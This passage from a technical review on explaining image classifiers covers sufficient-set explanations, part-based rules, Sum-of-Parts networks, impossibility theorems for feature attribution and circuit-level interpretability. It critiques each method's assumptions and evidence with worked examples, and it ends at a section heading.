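In *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023) ran the same software separately on ResNet-50 and 3,923 ImageNet pictures, without allowing the sets to overlap. They found one set in 70% of the pictures, and the counts imply a mean of about 1.5 sets per picture. For ResNet-50, Shitole and colleagues reported a mean of 1.73 and a most common number of 1. So most pictures probably have only one set under this test, while a substantial minority have more.

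Chockler and colleagues' program, MultEX, finds more sufficient sets with a search that isn't tied to a grid. It ranks the pixels by how much they influence the classification, then shows the classifier only a small circle of the picture. The circle grows and moves towards higher-ranked pixels until the classifier returns the original label, and the program then removes unnecessary pixels. When the sets had to keep 90% of the original confidence, MultEX found at least two non-overlapping sets in 48% of the same pictures. When they only had to keep the original label in first place, the proportion rose to 92%, and the mean number of sets doubled from 1.7 to 3.4. The number of alternatives therefore depends partly on how much confidence an explanation must preserve.

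Chockler and colleagues also criticise the 90% rule for ignoring the other classes. If the network gave "dog" a probability of 0.30 for the full picture, a set that gives it 0.27 counts as sufficient even if "cat" now scores higher. In their run, 6% of the sets found on ImageNet were for a class that did not rank first.

Requiring that sufficient combinations not overlap can also undercount them. If ears and nose are sufficient, and so are nose and eyes, the two combinations count as one because both include the nose. Allowing them to share one patch helps if the nose fits inside a single patch, but not if it covers two.

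A complete list of minimal sufficient sets can be too long to write out. Because no minimal sufficient set can contain another, n regions can form at most C(n, ⌊n/2⌋) of them, as Chockler and colleagues prove. For 49 regions, the limit is about 63 trillion, and a classifier reaches it if it requires at least 24 visible regions, no matter which ones. For ANY ONE, the list is much shorter than the set of nonzero Harsanyi dividends. With ten regions, there are ten one-region sets and 1,023 nonzero dividends.

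Even an incomplete list of alternatives can help find mistakes. In one picture, ResNet-50 recognised a tennis racket from either of two areas that included part of the racket. It also returned "racket" for a piece of the player's shorts, with slightly higher confidence. A search that stopped after finding the racket would have missed the error on the shorts.

### Structured attention graphs

Shitole and colleagues display the alternatives in a structured attention graph. The program picks the three sets from the beam search that overlap least and places them at the top. Below each set, it shows every version with one patch deleted, along with the classifier's probability for that version. It keeps deleting patches from each smaller set until the probability falls below 40%.

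The scores below the top row add information missing from the list of sufficient sets. If the graph showed logits for the dog, removing regions would lower the score from 9 to 6 and then to 3 under SUM, but straight to 0 under ALL. A reader could then tell the two rules apart, even though both graphs start from the same full set.

One graph covers a seashore image that VGG misclassified as a shopping cart. The image includes a fence and its reflection, and the network gave "shopping cart" a probability above 83% when both were visible and 52% when only the fence was. The reflection alone was not enough for that classification. The graph therefore shows that the reflection contributed to the error, but not whether it strengthened the evidence from the fence or added separate evidence. Distinguishing these would require the logits with both parts visible, with each part alone, and with neither.

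To test whether the graphs help people, Shitole and colleagues asked participants to predict the classifier's response to new masked pictures. Each question showed a photograph with its predicted class and two copies with different parts covered. Participants chose the copy they thought would score higher for that class. They did this for ten photographs, answering first without an explanation and then with one.

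The main study had 60 engineering students in three groups, which saw structured attention graphs, I-GOS heatmaps or Grad-CAM heatmaps. Before they saw any explanation, participants' answers were close to random. With an explanation, participants averaged 8.6 correct answers out of ten for the graphs, 5.4 for I-GOS and 5.3 for Grad-CAM, where guessing would give 5. Participants with graphs were also more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones, while the heatmap groups were about equally confident in both. The graphs took longer to read than the heatmaps.

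Another 40 students tested two reduced versions of the graph. In the full version, clicking on one of the two masked copies highlighted the parts of the graph that shared patches with it. One new group used the graph without highlighting, and the other had highlighting but saw only the sufficient sets at the top. Both groups scored significantly lower than the group with the full version, although students using the graph without highlighting still scored higher than those using either kind of heatmap.

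These results are strong evidence that heatmaps poorly predict the effect of covering parts of a picture, but weaker evidence that the list of alternatives itself helps. The graph showed the classifier's scores for many masked pictures, and the questions were about masked pictures, so participants could partly look up the answers. The group that saw only the sufficient sets did worse, which suggests that an important part of the benefit came from the scores of the smaller sets. A closer control would have given the heatmap groups the same number of masked scores. The study also used only ten photographs, and all participants were students at one university.

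### Rules over named parts

A structured attention graph explains the classification of one picture, but the sufficient combinations of parts may differ between pictures of the same class. Li describes an earlier system designed to summarise a class with a few learned features. For downy woodpeckers, one feature responded to the red spot on the male's head and to a different area in females, which lack the spot. Either clue was enough for the right answer, so training did not push the system to separate them. A list of rules for the whole class can keep the two clues separate.

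Rathore and Tadepalli (2025), in *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, build such a list by giving names to the regions in each sufficient set. They need part labels for only some of the pictures. For their collections of cars and birds, they labelled 15% of the images in each class, using names such as head, wing, beak and background. The program then proceeds as follows:

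1. It divides an unlabelled picture into superpixels and finds a similar-looking labelled picture.
2. It matches the centre of each superpixel to a point in the labelled picture, using features from several layers of a convolutional network, and copies the part name found there. The matching favours pairs of points whose positions are consistent with the other matches.
3. It finds minimal sufficient sets of superpixels by beam search, with the same 90% threshold and the hidden areas blurred.
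4. It replaces the superpixels with their names, which gives sets such as {head, wing, beak}.
5. It picks the named set that occurs in the most pictures, removes those pictures, and repeats until it has covered them all.

The last step is a greedy set cover, because finding the shortest possible list is NP-hard. The resulting list may be longer than necessary.

Rathore and Tadepalli tested the copied names on PartImageNet, a collection of about 24,000 pictures with existing part labels. On average over its 158 classes, 84.28% of the superpixels received the right name, with 95% for sports cars and 84% for Walker hounds. A rule with more parts is more likely to include a wrong name. If each of three names had an independent 84.28% chance of being right, all three would be right about 60% of the time. This is a rough estimate, because real errors are probably not independent and several superpixels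 may share a name.

Greedy set cover also removes some of the alternatives that the method is meant to find. Suppose {head, wing} is sufficient in pictures 1 to 6, {head, beak} in pictures 4 to 8, and {tail} in pictures 7 to 10. The program first chooses {head, wing}, which covers six pictures, and then {tail}, which covers the other four. The resulting list is short and covers every picture, but it omits {head, beak}, which is sufficient in half of them, so it is not a complete list of the ways the classifier can recognise the class.

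Rathore and Tadepalli also add spatial relations, such as "above", "left of" and "adjacent to", so a set with a head and a body can become "head above body". They explain that {head, body} might cover 19% of the pictures while "head above body" covers 54%, because the relation also occurs in larger sets such as {head, body, tail}. But if that larger set is minimal, the head and body were not sufficient without the tail. A relation can therefore occur in many sufficient sets without being sufficient itself.

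A relational rule does not show that the classifier uses the relation. Most birds hold their heads above their bodies, so a rule that the head is above the body would have high coverage even for a classifier that ignored position. Testing whether the classifier uses the relation would require pictures with the parts rearranged.

Rathore and Tadepalli tested whether the rules carry over to new pictures by deriving them from 70% of each class and measuring how many of the remaining pictures they covered. Each test picture counted towards the first rule that applied to it. In fivefold cross-validation on ResNet-50's predictions, relational rules covered more pictures than part rules for the birds and cars, but not for ImageNet. The comparison slightly disadvantages the relational rules, because the researchers removed relations involving the background.

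Coverage on new pictures shows that the same sufficient sets recur within a class, but not that a rule predicts the classifier's answer, because the test leaves out the other classes. Nearly every bird has a head, wings and a beak, so {head, wing, beak} could be a valid rule for both an albatross and a bee-eater. Rathore and Tadepalli acknowledge that one explanation may hold for several classes and say the rules are not a substitute for the classifier. The rules list the parts but not their colour, shape or texture, which may be what distinguishes the species.

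### When more of the picture changes the answer

The rules also cannot express "unless", because they list only parts that must be visible, never parts that must be absent. This is adequate if the classifier is monotonic, meaning that uncovering more of the picture never makes a sufficient set insufficient. Shitole and colleagues call monotonicity a reasonable assumption. If it holds, a masked picture passes the threshold exactly when it contains at least one set from the complete list of minimal sufficient sets.

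*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) shows that pixels that are enough for a real classifier to give a label against a blank background may no longer be enough when more of the picture is visible. ResNet-50 classified a small set of pixels from a photograph as a ladybug, as it did the whole photograph. When a few more pixels from the same photograph were added to the set, ResNet-50 changed its answer to "eft", a young newt.

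The network classified a photograph of a washbasin as "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.60, but one set of pixels from the photograph gave a confidence of about 0.76. Adding more pixels to that set brought the confidence back down to 0.60, even though the network also classified the added pixels as a washbasin when they were shown alone. Evidence that favours a class by itself can therefore count against it in combination, and a list of sufficient sets can't show this.

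Camburu and colleagues describe how opposing evidence can disappear from an explanation. Their example is a simple model that adds up the opinions in a beer review. The review calls the appearance "amazing", the smell "good" and the taste "bad". The opinions on smell and taste cancel out, leaving the maximum score of 1. The minimal sufficient set contains only "amazing" and "appearance", even though the model used all three opinions.

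Sufficient sets are also less useful for explaining a classification that something is absent. In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) give the example of brain scans classified as "no tumour", which contain no tumour for a mask to isolate. To test what evidence was missing, they take the sufficient set from a similar scan that the network classified as showing a tumour, then gradually move pixels in the tumour-free scan towards the values in that set until the classification changes.

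Logic-based methods avoid the blank-background problem with a stricter definition. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features that guarantees the classification whatever values the other features take. Kelly and Chockler prove that this is equivalent to a causal explanation that holds in every possible context. This guarantee is very hard to meet for photographs, since the rest of the picture could contain anything, so *FAME* (2026) requires it only for small changes to the original input.

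*MiSS* (Xing and Lagniez, 2026) uses a statistical definition of sufficiency for three-dimensional shapes. It replaces the parts outside a set with random pieces of other shapes, and counts the set as sufficient if the classification stays the same in a chosen proportion of trials. The result therefore depends less on any one filler, although it still depends on where the replacement pieces come from. The program checks that a set is minimal by removing one part at a time, but this check is conclusive only if the classifier is monotonic.

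*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to concepts such as "harbour" or "forest" instead of image regions. The method uses CLIP, a model trained on pictures and text, to find a direction for each concept in the classifier's internal features, then erases chosen concepts from those features. Each concept has a sign that shows whether the picture's features point towards or away from it. An explanation can therefore include "not countryside", which the part rules cannot express.

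Their method also lists contrastive explanations, the minimal sets whose removal changes the answer. For a monotonic classifier, these can be derived from the sufficient sets, because each must contain at least one member of every sufficient set. On the dog, with the 90% threshold on the logit, removing any one region is enough under both SUM and ALL, so contrastive sets don't help to distinguish the two rules.

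Like Xing and Lagniez, Canizales and colleagues assume monotonicity to make the search feasible, and they report experiments that support the assumption for their concepts. For cars that a ResNet-18 classified correctly, one search still found an average of 548 sufficient sets of concepts per picture with one erasure method and 92 with another. To make the results readable, Canizales and colleagues count how often each set recurs across many pictures with the same outcome and show the most common ones.

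## The case for classifiers built to sum over groups of regions

A classifier can have hundreds of sufficient sets for one picture because nothing in its training limits their number. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) proposes changing the classifier so that it selects up to 20 groups of patches, classifies each group on its own, and outputs a weighted sum of the results. The paper argues that regions that count together, such as ears, nose and eyes, need a joint score because separate scores fail in principle, even for very simple rules.

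They call networks of this kind self-attributing. The output for a picture x has the form

f(x) = Σ θᵢ(x) · h(x restricted to Gᵢ)

where Gᵢ is a group of regions, h scores the picture with only that group visible, and θᵢ(x) is the group's weight. The product of the two is the group's contribution, αᵢ. In BagNet the groups are fixed square windows, and in the simplest models of this kind each region is its own group.

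### Insertion error

To measure how well a set of contributions describes a scoring rule, You and colleagues reveal a selection S of regions and compare the change in the score with the contributions of the groups that S contains. In the notation for masked scores, the insertion error is

E(S) = | v(S) − v(∅) − Σ αᵢ |

with the sum over the groups Gᵢ that lie entirely inside S. The total insertion error adds this up over all 2ᵈ selections of d regions. It is stricter than the insertion test, which reveals regions in only one order.

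For the three-region dog under ALL, the errors are as follows.

| Visible regions | Number of selections | Score | Error with separate scores 3, 3, 3 | Error with separate scores 0, 0, 0 | Error with one group of three worth 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Two | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Three | 1 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | | 27 | 9 | 0 |

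The Shapley values are 3, 3 and 3, and their total error is 27. The lowest total error that separate scores can reach is 9, when all three scores are 0. Giving each region a small positive score a lowers the error on the full picture by 3a but raises the combined error on the six partial selections by 9a. Unequal scores don't help, because averaging them over all rearrangements of the three regions never increases the total. So the separate scores with the lowest insertion error imply that none of the dog's regions matters.

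You et al. also define a deletion error, which compares the score lost by covering S with the contributions of all groups that overlap S. Under ALL, the best separate scores are 4.5 each, with a total error of 18, while the Shapley values again have a total error of 27. Neither 0, 0, 0 nor 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 adds up to the dog's score of 9.

### Why separate scores fail and groups succeed

Because ALL is easy to approximate by insertion, You and colleagues prove their insertion bound for a rule with two overlapping combinations. They divide the regions into three equal parts, S₁, S₂ and S₃. The score rises by 1 if S₁ and S₂ are fully visible, and by 1 if S₂ and S₃ are. With one region in each part, the two combinations could be "ears and nose" and "nose and eyes".

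In their proof, You and colleagues treat the search for the best separate scores as a linear program, which minimises a linear quantity under linear constraints. Every linear program has a dual problem, and any permitted solution of the dual gives a lower bound on the total error of separate scores. Some permitted solutions give only the trivial bound of zero, so they solved the problem numerically for up to 20 regions. The total errors followed an exponential curve, and they conjecture that this growth is exponential in general.

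An argument using the pairwise difference proves the conjecture for insertion. When each region has a separate score and the scores are added, the pairwise difference is always zero. But for a selection that contains all of S₁ and S₂ and any part of S₃, the true score has a pairwise difference of 1 for any region from S₁ paired with any region from S₂. The errors on the four selections used to calculate this difference must therefore add up to at least 1. There are 2^(d/3) ways to choose the part of S₃, and each gives a separate set of four selections, so the total error is at least 2^(d/3). Setting every score to zero gives a total error of twice that. The smallest possible error therefore lies between these two totals, which both double with every three regions added.

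You et al. prove that if the score is a sum of m terms, each the product of one group's visible features, then m groups are enough to reduce the error to zero. The proof gives each product its own group. Covering any feature in a group sets the product to zero and also removes the group's contribution from the sum. They extend this from one term to m by induction.

The Harsanyi dividends already give a similar result, because they are the coefficients of such products. The theorem therefore covers every classifier, but it can require one group for each nonzero dividend, and even a simple rule such as ANY ONE has a great many of them.

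You et al. attribute the failure of separate scores to correlated features. The theorem involves no data, though, so "correlated" here means that the rule multiplies the features together, not that they tend to occur together in photographs.

They also use the theorem to explain why earlier self-attributing networks were inaccurate, which is a larger inference. The theorem keeps the contributions for one picture fixed as regions are removed, but the definition lets the weights θᵢ(x) change with the picture. A network could therefore match ALL exactly by giving ears, nose and eyes 3 each when all three are visible and 0 otherwise. The bound limits how well one picture's scores predict the results for masked copies, but it limits a model's accuracy only if the weights are fixed.

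### Total error and average error

In You and colleagues' fitted curves, total error grows exponentially with the number of regions, but the average error per selection shrinks. Each added region increases the total insertion error by about 22% and the total deletion error by about 94%, while the number of selections grows by 100%.

For the two-combination rule with 18 regions, which has a full score of 2, the smallest total insertion error is between 64 and 128. The average error over the 262,144 selections is therefore below 0.0005, compared with 0.25 for three regions.

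For ALL with d regions and a full score of 1, the smallest total deletion error is C(d, ⌊d/2⌋) − 1, which is 251 for ten regions and 184,755 for twenty. The corresponding average errors are 0.25 and 0.18, and the average falls roughly in proportion to 1/√d as d grows.

A low average error doesn't make separate scores good explanations, because the average gives every selection of regions equal weight. With 49 regions, more than 99% of selections show between 14 and 35 regions, and a person who wants to understand a decision may have little interest in those pictures. If all 49 regions are necessary, scores of zero are wrong only for the original photograph, which is the one selection that shows every region.

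Other weightings give different answers. If every size of selection counts equally, 3, 3, 3 and 0, 0, 0 tie on the three-region dog, with an average insertion error of 2.25. The occlusion map, 9, 9, 9, is best for showing what happens when one region is covered. Dividing up the actual score requires numbers that add up to 9, such as 3, 3, 3. The group of three worth 9 is correct for every selection, so its advantage doesn't depend on the choice of average, which makes this a stronger argument for groups than the growth of the total.

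### How Sum-of-Parts works

The theorem shows that suitable groups exist but not how to find them. Sum-of-Parts learns to choose them for each image, starting from an existing classifier called the backbone. For ImageNet, the backbone is a vision transformer that divides each image into 196 patches.

1. **Group generator.** A copy of most of the backbone computes features for each patch. An attention layer uses them to score the patches in up to 20 different ways, and the top 20% each time, about 39 patches, become a group. Blurring the attention scores makes the groups more contiguous.
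2. **Frozen backbone.** The original classifier runs on each group separately, with all other patches black, and returns a logit yᵢ.
3. **Group selector.** A second attention layer compares the backbone's internal features for each group with the weights for the class. It gives each group a weight cᵢ between 0 and 1, and many of these are exactly 0.
4. **Sum.** The output for the class is Σ cᵢyᵢ.

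Training changes the generator and selector but not the backbone, and uses only the class labels. Keeping only the top 20% of attention scores blocks the gradient, so during training the program also multiplies each group's term by the attention inside the group minus the attention outside it. This gives the generator a training signal for which patches to favour.

The selector produces its weights with sparsemax, so they always add up to 1. The output is therefore a weighted average of the groups' logits, whereas the theorem adds the groups' contributions. Suppose the backbone scores 1 for ears and nose together, and another 1 for nose and eyes together. The full picture scores 2, but averaging the two pairs gives only 1, and only a group with all three regions would reach 2. In this respect, the network is closer to a list of sufficient sets, each of which should be enough to recognise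 the object, than to a sum of separate effects.

### Accuracy and the choice of groups

You et al. tested the method on ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with object outlines, using one picture from each of 919 classes. Names ending in "-F" denote saliency methods that they converted into classifiers by showing the backbone only the top-ranked 20% of patches. One of them, LIME, fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs for randomly masked pictures. Overlap is the area that a group and the object share, divided by the area they cover together.

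| Model | Error rate | Overlap with object | Insertion test (higher is better) | Deletion test (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone, whole picture | 0.097 | – | – | – |
| Sum-of-Parts | 0.267 | 0.630 | 0.930 | 0.109 |
| SHAP-F | 0.306 | 0.391 | 0.878 | 0.421 |
| LIME-F | 0.327 | 0.360 | 0.859 | 0.476 |
| BagNet | 0.501 | 0.314 | 0.626 | 0.595 |

Sum-of-Parts had the lowest error of the fifteen explainable models, but it made almost three times as many errors as its backbone. The comparison with BagNet doesn't isolate the benefit of flexible groups, because BagNet's underlying network is different and weaker. SHAP-F and LIME-F have the same backbone as Sum-of-Parts, but they use one group, whereas Sum-of-Parts uses up to 20. You et al. report that performance levels off at five groups and that using only two raises the error by 6 percentage points. Sum-of-Parts with two groups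 would therefore have an error of about 0.33, similar to that of LIME-F with one. Much of its advantage may come from using more of the image.

Sum-of-Parts has a perfect fidelity score, meaning that its contributions add up to its output, but every self-attributing network has this property by construction. You et al. also adapted the insertion and deletion tests of faithfulness to groups, growing or shrinking all the groups at once and measuring each model against its own full prediction. Sum-of-Parts did best on both tests for ImageNet but had the worst deletion score on MultiRC, a reading-comprehension task. They explain that a model that averages over several flowers in a picture loses little when one is removed, even if its explanation is accurate. The deletion test therefore penalises this kind of redundancy, the ANY ONE pattern.

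They also checked whether the shape of the groups reveals the class, since the generator would then be classifying the image itself. A convolutional network given only the masks identified the class 0.10% of the time for Sum-of-Parts, which is chance level, and up to 13.40% of the time for the converted saliency methods. A simpler linear classifier reached 2.62% on the Sum-of-Parts masks, so the shapes probably carry a little information about the class.

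The groups tend to follow objects without any training on outlines, with an overlap of 0.630. In correctly classified pictures, 64.9% of the group area was on the object, compared with 57.3% in misclassified ones. But overlap measures how sensible the groups look to people. If a classifier relied on the background, groups that explained it accurately would have low overlap. In another test, people saw the groups for four candidate classes and guessed which class the model had predicted. With 100 pictures and three people per picture, the error bars were too wide to identify a best method.

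The most practical application was in cosmology. Weak lensing maps show how matter is distributed across the sky, and a convolutional network can use them to estimate Ωₘ, the average density of matter in the universe, and σ₈, how unevenly that matter is spread. Weiqiu You and colleagues asked which structures the estimates depend on. Voids, regions with little matter, had an average weight of 50.7% for Ωₘ and 41.5% for σ₈, compared with 34.0% and 28.5% for dense clusters. Many voids had a weight of 100%, in line with an earlier finding that voids matter most in low-noise maps.

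These percentages describe the selector in a new model whose mean squared error, 0.025, is well above the original network's 0.009. The labels are also loose, because a group counts as a cluster if more than 1.5% of its pixels are very dense, even if most of it is something else. You et al. note that voids cover much more of the sky than clusters, which may partly explain why voids play a larger role.

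### What happens inside a group

Suppose Sum-of-Parts puts the dog's ears, nose and eyes in one group with a weight of 1. The backbone gives the group a score of 9 under SUM, ALL, ANY ONE and ANY TWO, so the explanation is the same for all four rules. It shows where the evidence is but not how the backbone combines it. Learning that would require masking parts of the group, and there are about 550 billion ways to choose which patches to mask in a group of 39.

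If a single group contained the whole picture, the model would be identical to the backbone, with an error of 0.097 and perfect fidelity, but it would explain nothing. The 20% limit prevents this, but You and colleagues chose it in advance. If the decisive combination covers nine patches, the group has to include about 30 others, and a combination of 60 patches would not fit in any group.

The zero-error theorem doesn't extend to the trained network either. When someone covers the nose, the generator can choose different groups, the backbone rescores those that included the nose, and the selector redistributes the weights. The contributions for the original picture therefore may not predict the output for the masked one. They also don't explain the decisions the backbone makes on its own, since the gap in error rates means the network and the backbone disagree on at least 17% of the test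 pictures.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau and colleagues (2022) make a more general argument against separate scores in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their results apply to methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. Completeness means that the features' values add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output. Linearity, as they use the term, means that when a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's value comes from its own function.

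Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) prove in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* that if the score depends on only one feature, a complete method that gives irrelevant features zero must assign that feature the score at its actual value minus the score at its baseline value. The attribution therefore depends only on the function's values at those two points.

In two hypothetical classifiers, the dog score depends only on the brightness of the nose. Both output 9 at the nose's actual brightness and 0 when it is black, so the nose's attribution is 9 in both. But making the nose slightly brighter raises the score in one classifier and lowers it in the other. Someone who sees the attribution and answers "it rises" with probability p is right with probability p for the first classifier and 1 − p for the second, so no way of reading the attribution can guarantee more than 50% accuracy on both.

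Bilodeau and colleagues prove this for any class of models flexible enough to contain such pairs, including ordinary neural networks. Their results cover tasks such as predicting the effect of a small change, detecting reliance on a spurious feature, and finding a change that would alter the outcome. The theorems rule out a guarantee that one input's attributions are enough to do these tasks for every model in the class. They don't show that the attributions divide the score incorrectly, or that they are misleading for every trained network. In experiments with image classifiers, however, the common methods performed close to chance.

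The theorems concern what a reader can infer from attribution methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both, so Sarpong and Commey's description of the result is too broad when they say that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

They are also not about joint evidence, since the failure occurs even when only one feature matters. Scoring groups of regions therefore does not avoid the failure. A group's score also compares two points, the group visible and the group covered, and does not measure the points in between.

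Bilodeau et al. recommend defining the question precisely and then testing the model directly, although You et al. write that these theorems offer no clear way forward. For example, a researcher can find out whether a brighter nose raises the score by brightening the nose and running the classifier again.

### How defenders of attribution reply

Taimeskhanov and Garreau blame the requirements that an attribution method be complete, be linear, and give irrelevant features zero. They prove that when the score is nearly linear, any method meeting all three must stay close to the gradient multiplied by the input, so it may inherit the known faults of that method. They keep only linearity. Their method assigns values to very simple functions and adds these values up to describe a whole model. In one version, a feature's value is the average score when that feature keeps its actual value and the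 others vary uniformly over their range.

With the rectifier formulas for the dog, this gives each region 6 under SUM, 1.5 under ALL, 9 under ANY ONE and 7.5 under ANY TWO. Separate scores can therefore distinguish the four rules if they don't have to add up to 9. But without the other requirement, an irrelevant patch of grass would get about 8.6 under ANY ONE, nearly as much as the ears, because the dog's regions are usually partly visible in the average.

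Another reply is to prove a guarantee for a narrower use. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) ask whether a feature can be ignored if its SHAP values are zero on all the data. In their counterexample, the data lie on a ring and the function depends on a feature whose SHAP values are all zero. This can happen because SHAP also evaluates the function away from the ring, where the function's values can cancel the feature's effect. But if the SHAP values are zero for every combination of the values that individual features take, the function doesn't depend on the feature anywhere in that range. In practice, this means shuffling each column of the data separately before computing the SHAP values. The guarantee is useful for tables, but shuffling every pixel among photographs would produce noise. It also concerns features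 that never matter, while a saliency map is about one picture.

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* addresses a separate criticism of how SHAP represents missing features. It changes the masked score and argues that SHAP scores based on a suitable replacement are safe to use. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves another limit: when features carry nearly the same information, no ranking from a single model can be faithful, stable and complete at once. For example, one trained network may rely on the left ear and another on the right. Averaging over many networks gives both ears a fair share of the credit, but it hides which ear a particular network uses.

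Christoph Molnar, who has written a book on SHAP, argues in *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* that a method can do more good than harm even if it fails in some constructed cases. In Molnar's experience, different methods usually give a coherent picture of the same model. Molnar shows that SHAP values match the model's own terms in linear regression and other additive models, but concedes that the values are harder to interpret when features interact.

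## The case for reading combinations from units inside the network

Most of the methods described so far explain a score using areas of the picture. Other researchers think we should examine units inside the network instead. A convolutional network combines parts in its later layers, so a combination should be easiest to see in the unit that forms it.

In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) favour explaining a classifier's output through units inside the network rather than through individual pixels, which saliency maps use. They argue that a pixel's meaning depends on the pixels around it, and that a change in brightness alters every pixel without changing what the image shows. They would rather ask whether "floppy ear" mattered to the output than whether the colour of one pixel did.

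### A unit that needs all three parts

Suppose three units in one layer detect ears, a nose and eyes, each with an output between 0 (absent) and 1 (clearly present). A unit in the next layer computes

max(0, ears + nose + eyes − 2)

If one part is missing, the other two add up to at most 2, so the output is 0. Without the −2, the rectifier changes nothing and the unit outputs a plain sum.

| Ears | Nose | Eyes | Plain sum | Unit with −2 |
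|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0 |

The last row shows that the parts must also be clear enough. Multiplying the unit's output by 9 gives the ALL rule from the three-region dog.

Reading such constants could save a lot of masking. For example, the earlier rule outputs 9 when at least k of 49 regions are visible, and tests on single regions usually can't reveal k. A network can compute this rule as 9·max(0, t − k + 1) − 9·max(0, t − k), where t is the number of visible regions, so anyone who can read the two constants knows k. In a real network, the difficulty is finding out what each unit detects.

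### From floppy ears to "Labrador retriever"

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* studies GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1). It uses feature visualisation, which adjusts an image until a detector's output is high, to show what the detector responds to. For several detectors, this produced images of floppy ears, which seemed to differ in how droopy and long the ears were and in what surrounded them.

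The next step is to estimate how much each detector contributed to a class's score by multiplying the detector's output by the rate at which the score rises with that output. For a photograph of a Labrador retriever, this method traced part of the evidence for the correct class to the floppy-ear detectors.

The researchers checked the meaning of GoogLeNet's units in three ways. They generated images to excite each unit without using a model of natural pictures, so everything in an image was there because it made the unit fire. They looked at photographs that excited the unit to different degrees. They also generated varied images to see whether the unit had other meanings. These checks cover only what each unit detects. The researchers estimated the ear detectors' effect on "Labrador retriever" with a linear approximation and did not test it by switching the detectors off.

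On the dog, that approximation is exact for the joining unit, which outputs 1 and raises the score by 9 per unit of output. One layer earlier, it gives each of the three part detectors 1 × 9 = 9, for a total of 27 when the score is only 9. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* acknowledges that nonlinear interactions might undermine attribution, but argues that adjacent layers have an essentially linear relationship and that attribution from high-level features has been more consistent in practice than attribution from pixels. Inside the joining unit, each part adds 1 before the rectifier, but an explanation that lists these three contributions and omits the −2 makes ALL look like SUM.

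### Dog heads and cars

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) read the weights that connect units in InceptionV1. They call a group of connected units a circuit. A filter has a separate weight for each position in its window, so the weights also show where a part should be.

One circuit that detects dog heads spans four layers. The network keeps separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads over three of those layers, and each pathway inhibits the other. Later units respond to either direction. Units for a head joined to a neck respond only when the head is on the correct side. The circuit's weights are evidence that the network uses the arrangement of eyes, fur and snout, when it could have detected them in any arrangement.

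Another circuit feeds a car detector. Window features excite the unit when they appear at the top of its field, and wheel features when they appear at the bottom. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, add that the same features in the opposite positions inhibit it. A simplified version, with made-up weights, is

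max(0, windows above + wheels below − windows below − wheels above − 1)

This gives 1 for an upright car and 0 for an upside-down one. An office block with windows above and below also scores 0. However, the excitation from windows and wheels would look the same in a unit that activates only when both are present and in one that adds them up. The constant determines which kind of unit it is, so a diagram of the connections alone doesn't show that the evidence is joint.

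Olah and colleagues set out seven checks and applied them most fully to simpler units that detect curves:

1. Images generated to excite the unit show curves.
2. The photographs that excite it most contain curves in the expected direction.
3. It responds as expected to artificial drawings of curves.
4. When a photograph is rotated, the unit's response fades and the unit for the next direction takes over.
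5. The incoming weights implement a recognisable method for detecting curves.
6. Later units that use it detect things made of curves, such as circles and spirals.
7. Weights set by hand according to this method largely reproduce the unit's behaviour.

The evidence for the dog-head detector came from generated images, photographs and the network's weights. Olah and colleagues did not edit the circuit's weights to check their account of it, a more demanding test that they left for later work. Their evidence therefore shows more about how the network builds the detector than about how much any particular classification depends on it.

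### How many parts have their own unit

A few well-understood units don't show that parts usually have a unit that detects them. In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) searched AlexNet for detectors of 105 labelled parts from 16 kinds of object, after training the network further to detect objects. To help the filters match the parts, they cropped the pictures to the object, adjusted the position and size of each response to fit the part, and searched for the best combination of filters.

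Even so, only 34 of the 105 parts passed the threshold, an average precision of 30 out of 100. Average precision is high when a detector finds most examples with few false alarms. In the last convolutional layer, the best combinations scored 59.1 for cats' heads, 20.3 for cats' ears and 5.6 for cats' eyes. This AlexNet therefore represented cats' heads much better than the ears and eyes that a person might expect it to build them from.

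Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also had people look at the ten pictures of each class that most strongly activated each of the layer's 256 filters. On average, 7% of the filters consistently responded to a part of the object, 3% to background and 10% to something else, such as a colour, a piece of a part or an assembly of several parts. Most did not respond consistently to any one concept. Yet this test raised the number of labelled parts with a detector from 34 to 59, because a filter can respond to wheels in the ten pictures that activate it most and still respond to many other things elsewhere. This helps explain why earlier researchers, who inspected a few strong responses, thought part detectors were more common.

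The 7% figure also needs careful interpretation because the researchers assessed filters for each class separately. An excellent wheel detector would count as meaningless for cats, so the share of filters that detect a part of at least one kind of object must be higher than the average for a single class.

To find out which filters mattered, the researchers set each one's output to zero and measured the fall in the class score. About nine of the 256 filters stood out for each class, and 40% of these detected parts. The average score was 69.2. Removing all nine or so filters lowered it by 48.6 points, while removing all the others lowered it by 28.8. These losses add up to 77.4, more than the entire score, so the two sets of filters do not contribute additively unless the score is negative with every filter off. Some of the dependence between the sets may come from how the network calculates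 its final score.

### Units with several meanings

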